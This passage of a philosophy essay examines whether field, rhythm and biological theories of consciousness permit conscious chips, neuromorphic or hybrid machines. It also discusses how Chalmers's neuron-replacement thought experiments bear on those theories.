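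Analogue computation raises a bigger problem for chips. On Corey Maley's account, which Campero and colleagues cite, an analogue device represents a larger quantity by a larger physical magnitude, as a mercury thermometer does, whereas a digital device represents it by digits, and the binary digits for a larger quantity may include fewer 1s. If the computation that matters for consciousness is essentially analogue, a conventional chip can only approximate it. McFadden describes the brain's electromagnetic field as performing analogue computation, so his theory is partly computational if analogue processes count as computation, though no conventional chip could satisfy it.

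Much of the dispute about whether consciousness "is computation" is therefore about how broadly to define "computation". Broadening the definition to include analogue processes doesn't give a conventional chip the relevant field, and it doesn't explain why the analogue process should matter to experience if a digital approximation has nearly the same effects.

Campero and colleagues ask separately whether an objection threatens computational functionalism and whether it rules out consciousness in digital machines. They think physical timing requires at most a richer notion of computation and leaves digital consciousness possible. They see nothing in brain rhythms themselves that conflicts with computational functionalism. On their classification, the biological complexity that Godfrey-Smith emphasises makes digital consciousness unlikely but not impossible, while a requirement for analogue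 processing or for a certain kind of electromagnetic field rules it out.

Chandaria and colleagues treat theories like McFadden's as limits on which materials can realize a given kind of organization, rather than as a separate level of description. This is a useful way to combine views. For example, someone could hold that consciousness requires a global workspace and that only a field can provide the right kind.

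### Oscillators and brain-like chips

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, estimate how strongly the evidence supports consciousness in various systems according to 13 views of consciousness. One of these views, "field mechanisms", is based on the electromagnetic theories. It predicts that conventional digital computers aren't conscious but typically allows that other artificial systems could be, provided their local fields join up and keep distinct information.

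Shiller and colleagues started from a probability of one in six that the large language models of 2024 were conscious. On the field view, the evidence reduced this to about one in 50. The view that looks for similarity to living organisms gave the same figure, and a small panel of experts found that view about three times as plausible as the field view. Shiller and colleagues warn against taking the probabilities themselves seriously, because the starting point is largely arbitrary. The low figure for the field view is unsurprising, since the view treats structured fields as the main evidence of consciousness and computers don't use them.

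The easiest requirement to meet with a machine is a physical rhythm. If an engineer joins two electronic oscillators so that current flows between them, they follow, to a first approximation, the same equation as two weakly coupled patches of cortex. If their preferred frequencies are 40 and 44 Hz and the coupling strength K is 20 per second, they lock when:

sin φ = 25/40, so φ is about 39 degrees

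A program that solves the equation also arrives at 39 degrees, but only as a number in memory. Some artificial neural networks work this way. Each unit has a phase as well as a level of activity, and units that represent the same object move towards the same phase. The network may use synchrony to tell objects apart, as von der Malsburg thought the brain does, but the graphics chip that runs it contains no corresponding oscillators. The network's synchrony should count as real under a theory concerned only with what synchrony does, but not under one that requires a physical rhythm, however well the network performs.

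Neuromorphic chips, which engineers model loosely on the brain, fall on both sides of this line. Intel's Loihi chips send spikes between artificial neurons, but they store each neuron's voltage as a digital number. The BrainScaleS-2 chip, developed in Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits in which a real voltage rises, leaks away and triggers a spike. It runs about 1,000 times faster than a brain, so a 40 Hz rhythm would become a physical rhythm at 40,000 Hz. If a theory requires only a physical rhythm among interacting parts, such a chip should be a serious candidate for consciousness, unless the theory can explain why the frequency matters. Campero and colleagues note that an argument against digital consciousness might not apply to neuromorphic machines.

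An analogue chip wouldn't satisfy McFadden, because its designers, like those of conventional chips, try to stop stray fields from disturbing the circuits. It wouldn't fully satisfy Godfrey-Smith either, since he also wants something resembling cell membranes.

### Chips that use their fields

A chip may already have used its own stray fields by accident. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson and colleagues at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections users can rearrange. According to *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, they began with random arrangements, tested how well each could tell two tones apart, and kept and varied the better ones. After 5,000 generations, they had a circuit that did this efficiently. Some of its components had no wired connection to the input or the output, yet the circuit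 worked less well without them. The researchers concluded that the circuit was probably using electromagnetic coupling between its components.

The coupling may not have been through a field in the sense McFadden needs, because components on one chip can also disturb one another through their shared power supply. Even so, the experiment suggests that silicon isn't the obstacle, since components can influence one another without a dedicated wire unless designers prevent it, and an evolutionary process may put that influence to use. The experiment gives no reason to think the circuit felt anything, and a theory on which any useful stray coupling produced experience would have to count some very simple devices as conscious.

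McFadden proposes to build such coupling in deliberately. His "hybrid digital-EMF" computer, which he admits is only a sketch, has three layers:

1. A digital layer runs ordinary programs, and some of its components also generate fields in a coordinated way.
2. In the field layer, those fields combine and interfere. Antennas, waveguides and materials with unusual electromagnetic properties would shape them.
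3. An interaction layer feeds the result back, using transistors sensitive to the surrounding field, so that the field changes what the digital components do.

This design copies the loop he sees in the brain. He thinks it might also save energy, since a field can carry information without extra wiring. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while the supercomputer Fugaku uses about 28 million. But he concedes that the source of the brain's efficiency is unknown, so the comparison is only weak support for computing with fields.

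Components that respond to fields would also respond to unwanted ones, so the machine would need shielding and sophisticated error correction. There is also no established method for training it, because neural networks learn by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error, and nobody knows how to do this for a field that affects many components at once. McFadden leaves open whether the machine would need a body to reason as people do.

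A deeper difficulty is that theories differ on what kind of field consciousness requires. Fields in antennas and waveguides typically alternate millions or billions of times a second, whereas the brain's mostly vary fewer than 100 times a second. McFadden's theory allows this difference, because it requires an integrated field that influences the system's behaviour but no particular frequency. Pockett's theory requires the right spatial pattern, so the same machine might be conscious according to his theory but not hers.

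McFadden thinks the only definitive proof of a theory of consciousness would be an artificial consciousness built on its principles. But building the hybrid machine wouldn't provide that proof, because a conventional computer could, in principle, simulate all three layers, including the way the fields interfere and alter the transistors. If the hybrid machine reported being in pain, the simulation would too, for the same computational reasons. McFadden would say that only the hybrid machine's report was true, but neither machine's reports could show whether he was right.

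## Does the thought experiment of replacing neurons with chips refute these views?

A machine's own reports can't settle whether it feels anything, so David Chalmers started with someone who is certainly conscious and imagined engineers gradually turning that person into a machine. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he uses this thought experiment to defend the principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious brain has the same experiences. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. The organization is fine-grained enough if it determines how the system would behave in any situation. Two systems with the same organization are functional duplicates, whatever they are made of.

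Chalmers claims only that the principle holds under the actual laws of nature. He accepts that a duplicate without experience is conceivable.

### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a conscious person has no experience.
2. A series of small steps connects the person to the duplicate. At each step engineers swap one more neuron for a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so behaviour never changes.
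3. Somewhere in the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. It is implausible that experience vanishes suddenly, because replacing a single neuron would then wipe out a rich experience. Nothing else in the laws of nature works like that.
5. It is implausible that experience fades, because someone halfway along would be rational and yet wrong about nearly everything he felt.
6. So the duplicate probably does have experience after all.

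The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Chalmers imagines Joe, a man halfway through the series, at a basketball game. Joe sees pale pink where he once saw bright red, and his throbbing headache has become a slight twinge. But he still praises the vivid uniforms and complains about his head, and he believes what he says, because his judgements depend on the same processing as before.

The philosopher John Searle suggested a different outcome, in which the patient is horrified to be going blind but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not be horrified, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and nobody thinks the chips alone are producing a new belief. He also considers people who are blind but insist that they can see, and says that their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is damaged.

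That reply assumes that Joe is healthy, which is true only if health depends on functional organization alone. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Ned Block's objection that something is badly wrong with Joe, since the process by which he examines his own experience is misfiring.

### Dancing qualia

A second version involves a switch. If the person and the duplicate have different experiences, then somewhere in the series there are two brains that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but produce noticeably different experiences. Engineers build the silicon version of that tenth and install it in the person's head as a backup. When they flip the switch, control passes from the neurons to the chips, and red turns to blue, or a vivid colour turns faint. They can flip it back and forth while the person pays full attention, and the person never notices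 a change.

Chalmers at first thought the dancing qualia argument was the more powerful of the two, but according to Mogensen he now prefers fading qualia. Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that if the back of the brain sends exactly the same signals to the front before and after the switch between neurons and chips, it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience. This seems right, at least for anyone who thinks that colour experience occurs at the back of the brain and judgements about it occur elsewhere.

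### What happens to the field

Chalmers doesn't discuss electromagnetic fields. The effect of his argument on field theories depends on how the chips deal with the field:

| What the chips do | Does the person behave as before? | Does the brain's field survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a field that affects neurons | No, at least in detail | No |
| Produce the same field | Yes | Yes |
| Calculate the field's effects without producing it | Yes | No |
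| Ignore a field that affects nothing | Yes | No |

### Chips that ignore a field that matters

A chip that responds only to synaptic input would not reproduce the small shifts in spike timing that the brain's electromagnetic field can cause, so it would not duplicate the neuron. Chalmers says that his principle doesn't apply to systems that fail to duplicate the original, so the argument doesn't refute McFadden's theory in this case.

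But suppose engineers replace half the neurons in a patch of cortex, evenly spread, with chips that neither respond to the field nor produce one. The field falls by about half, and a 1.6-millisecond shift in a surviving neuron's spikes shrinks to 0.8 milliseconds. If the person still says that colours look vivid, he is in much the same position as Joe, though he isn't an exact duplicate of his former self. McFadden avoids this problem only if losing the field changes behaviour a good deal, and in a way that fits the lost experience. His theory does predict something of the kind, since he thinks the field is needed for conscious control and for learning new skills.

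### Chips that produce the field

Engineers could instead give each chip a pair of electrodes that push current into the surrounding fluid at one point and draw it back at another, as the neuron did. McFadden and Pockett could both agree that the resulting person is conscious and that their experience need not fade during the replacement. This supports the idea that silicon can be conscious without showing that a conventional chip can be.

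Chalmers's procedure removes the electromagnetic field. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced by chips, he discards the converters between them and connects the chips digitally. A computational functionalist would say this makes no difference to experience, but a field theorist would say experience starts to disappear at this step.

If a separate chip replaces each neuron and all the chips run in real time, those that replace synchronous neurons will send pulses at the same moments and influence one another as the neurons did. A rhythm theory that requires only real, synchronized pulses, in any material, could therefore count the fully silicon brain as conscious even with no field around it.

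The later stages of the thought experiment are harder for rhythm theories to answer. Chalmers extends the series by replacing neurons with tiny people who each do one neuron's job, then having them take over one another's jobs until a single person does them all from written records. Engineers could likewise merge the chips until one fast processor updates every simulated neuron in turn and sends the results to the body on time. Behaviour would stay the same, but there would no longer be many parts pulsing together. At that stage the rhythm theorist has to say that experience fades or vanishes unnoticed.

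Theories that require a living membrane or a biological brain state face the problem as soon as the first neurons are replaced. Brown's remarks on Commander Data show that he would give up type identity theory if engineers succeeded.

The switch experiment can't test whether speed matters to experience, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain can't be spliced into it. Chalmers admits this limit but thinks it would be arbitrary for a change of speed to alter experience when no other change did. Someone who thinks experience depends on the frequency of a physical rhythm would disagree, because changing the speed would change that frequency.

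### Chips that calculate the field's effects

This is the hardest case for McFadden's theory. Each chip calculates what the field would have been at its location and adjusts its spikes accordingly, but produces no field. While some living neurons remain, the chips must also affect those neurons as the field would have, for instance through a fine electrode that changes a cell's voltage by the same 0.16 millivolts.

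Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, doubts that such chips are possible. The brain's field acts almost instantly, he argues, and a chip that gave the right answer too late would be no more equivalent to a neuron than a self-driving car that took seconds to recognise a pedestrian would be to a driver. But the sums look manageable. On McFadden's estimate, one neuron's firing noticeably disturbs the field around at most 200 others. If a chip adds up 200 contributions every tenth of a millisecond, it performs:

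200 × 10,000 per second = 2 million additions per second

A very cheap processor can do this. Faint contributions from further away also add up, but chips could share totals for each region. Parra makes a stronger point when he says that some physical systems would take longer than the age of the universe to simulate in full detail, but this matters only if a person's behaviour depends on such detail.

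If the chips work, McFadden has to say that a person can lose all experience while sincerely describing it. He has a decent explanation of how. On his theory, the conscious field in a living brain helps to cause the words "that hurts", so the words are evidence of pain, whereas in the silicon brain a calculation causes them. In a forum comment on *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, a reader objects that it would be a surprising coincidence if a brain and its simulation held the same beliefs about their experiences and only the brain's were true. For McFadden it isn't a coincidence, since the engineers copied the beliefs from a conscious original. But Joe, who is halfway through the replacement, is still conscious and is wrong about his own experience.

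### A field that affects nothing

If McFadden is right that the conscious field in Pockett's theory has no influence on behaviour, chips that replaced neurons without reproducing the field would need no special design to make up for its absence. The person would behave exactly as before but, on Pockett's theory, would feel nothing.

This is a bigger problem for her than the calculating chips are for McFadden, because on her theory experience has no influence on judgement even in ordinary people. She could reply that the same neurons produce both an ache and the words that describe it. That would explain why reports are usually accurate, but not why feelings suit the behaviour they accompany. If pain did nothing, the field pattern that goes with pulling a hand off a stove might just as well have felt pleasant.

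Chalmers also points out that the fine physical details of a brain change all the time while its functional organization stays the same. If experience depended on those details, our own qualia might be changing now without our noticing. Pockett's view is open to this objection, since even a phone call alters the field in the head.

Gómez-Emilsson agrees that the dancing qualia thought experiment seems to leave any substrate-bound experience with no effect. In the video *Consciousness Isn't Substrate-Neutral*, he answers that conscious processes act as hardware accelerators, specialised physical processes that do a job for the rest of the brain. Experience would then have an effect, but engineers could try to build something else that did the same job.

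### Are these the only options?

A defender can also question the choice between fading and sudden loss. *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024) warns against assuming that abrupt changes always need abrupt causes, since what matters about a system is often the stable state it settles into. For example, the rhythms of two coupled patches of cortex stay locked together as the coupling weakens, until it reaches a critical strength and the locking breaks. If experience required this locking, it could vanish after one small change without any strange break in the laws of nature. However, this reply helps only if the replacement parts are imperfect, because a functional duplicate keeps every influence at its original strength and the locking would never break.

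Mogensen has a subtler suggestion. If an experience is a single pattern of synchronized activity across the whole brain, and it must be brain activity, then as chips replace neurons it becomes less and less clear that the pattern still counts as brain activity, but the pattern doesn't turn into a different, dimmer one. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether Joe has his original bright experience or none at all, so he isn't seeing pale pink, and no conscious person is making a mistake. A field theorist could say something similar about how strong a field has to be for consciousness. Both replies require accepting borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, find hard to believe in. Mogensen thinks the weakest point is the assumption that an experience is a single brain-wide pattern.

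### Can engineers separate a neuron's job from its material?

The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the chips are far harder to build than the thought experiment suggests. The more functions a part has, the fewer materials can perform them all, and neurons have many. Because of how brains evolved, the processes that keep a neuron alive overlap with those that carry information. For example, ATP, the molecule that powers cells, also serves as a signal between them. Nitric oxide passes through membranes and acts on the machinery inside neighbouring cells. Much of a neuron's activity changes the neuron itself, which alters how it responds later, so its internal changes have to count among its outputs.

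Functionalists reply that a finer simulation would include these processes too. Chalmers says that if glia matter, they are parts of the organization, and engineers will replace them as well. In a comment on Parra's post, Mitchell Porter makes the same point about everything that happens in a neuron besides its spikes.

The reply works well for a simulation of a whole brain, in which simulated nitric oxide can act on simulated cells. It works less well for gradual replacement, because a chip among living neurons has to release the actual gas and respond to it. The half-replaced brains on which the argument depends are therefore the hardest to build. Another problem is the amount of computing required, which Cao points out is large even for simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond. She adds that if functionalists keep refining the description, they end up with a theory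 that only biological brains satisfy, which is what they set out to avoid.

Still, a neuron's voltage fluctuates at random, so even the original cell wouldn't fire exactly the same spikes if given the same input twice. A replacement only has to match the neuron's spikes as closely as the neuron itself would on a second run.

Cao's argument also doesn't show that a duplicate would lack experience. She says her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle, because he claims only that duplicates have the same experiences, and she doubts that silicon duplicates can exist.

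The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, combines several of these criticisms in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Following Block, he says that the thought experiment begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, something would happen to it during the replacement, and the person needn't notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Following Godfrey-Smith, he adds that fields, precise timing and metabolic demands would make a part-silicon brain work differently, so its behaviour would change. He gives the example of spikes that seem to protect neurons from a build-up of harmful forms of oxygen. He also distrusts the reply that we should imagine a perfect chip, since we learn little about the actual world by imagining what its laws probably forbid.

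This is a reasonable objection to swapping neurons, but field theorists can't rely on it, because the field could in principle be removed without replacing any neurons. Electronics could measure the brain's shared field and cancel it, while fine electrodes gave each cell the small push the field would have given. Every cell would keep its membrane, metabolism and nitric oxide. Nobody could do this to a whole brain today, but the electronics that opposed the natural field in slices of ferret cortex did a crude version of the cancelling. Turning the device up from 10% to 100% would gradually remove the field, and on McFadden's theory the person would lose all experience while continuing to describe it.

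### A difference in function or only in material

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel sorts biological views of consciousness into two kinds. On the first, computers can't match a conscious animal in what it broadly does, such as learning flexibly or picking out objects by sight. On the second, a computer could match all of this and still lack experience because it has the wrong fine-grained processes. He reads Godfrey-Smith as holding the first kind of view and Searle the second.

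McFadden makes a claim about function, that computers without conscious fields can't have general intelligence, and a claim about material, that a simulation of his hybrid machine would feel nothing. He could give up the claim about intelligence and keep the theory, but he would then need another reason to think that the chip's missing field matters. Pockett makes only a claim about material, and so does a rhythm theorist who insists on a physical oscillation even when a program does the same work without one.

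Those who claim a functional difference have to name an ability that consciousness requires and show that computers can't have it. Schwitzgebel suggests testing this claim with a frog. If frogs are conscious, the claim holds only if ordinary computers can never match what a frog can do. Those who claim only a material difference have to explain why consciousness, which looks like an important psychological property, makes no psychological difference.

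Defenders of these views also have to consider aliens. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that in a universe with perhaps a trillion galaxies, it would be suspiciously lucky if only creatures built like us were conscious. A species with a hydraulic nervous system might plan, talk and cooperate as well as we do. A permissive rhythm theory can allow that such a species is conscious, because fluid can pulse in step as well as ions can. Pockett's theory, which requires a layered electrical pattern, probably can't. The argument doesn't show that silicon is a suitable material, since evolution might always settle on something that chips lack.

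### What an unnoticed loss can show

Chalmers presents his argument as a test of plausibility, not a proof. He says that someone could in principle perform the switch experiment, that the subject would report a constant shade of red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. Schwitzgebel disputes it in *AI and Consciousness* because the subject would give that report whether or not the experience survived. He is right, since a report that is certain on both hypotheses can't favour either one. The experiment would show only that the chips functioned like the neurons they replaced.

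The argument therefore depends on the judgement that a rational, attentive person couldn't be so wrong about what he feels. Chalmers supports this by pointing out that in familiar cases, conscious beings can usually judge their experiences accurately when they aren't distracted or confused. But all the familiar cases involve living brains, in which the organization, the rhythm and the field are all present. We can't learn from them which of these keeps people's judgements accurate, or what would happen if someone separated them.

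Ordinary failures to notice don't settle the matter either. People often miss large changes in a scene, but they see the change once somebody points it out, whereas Joe could never see his. His predicament is stranger than any we know of, which makes a theory that implies it less likely to be true. But the predicament is not contradictory, and someone who already had good evidence that experience is a field could reasonably accept it.
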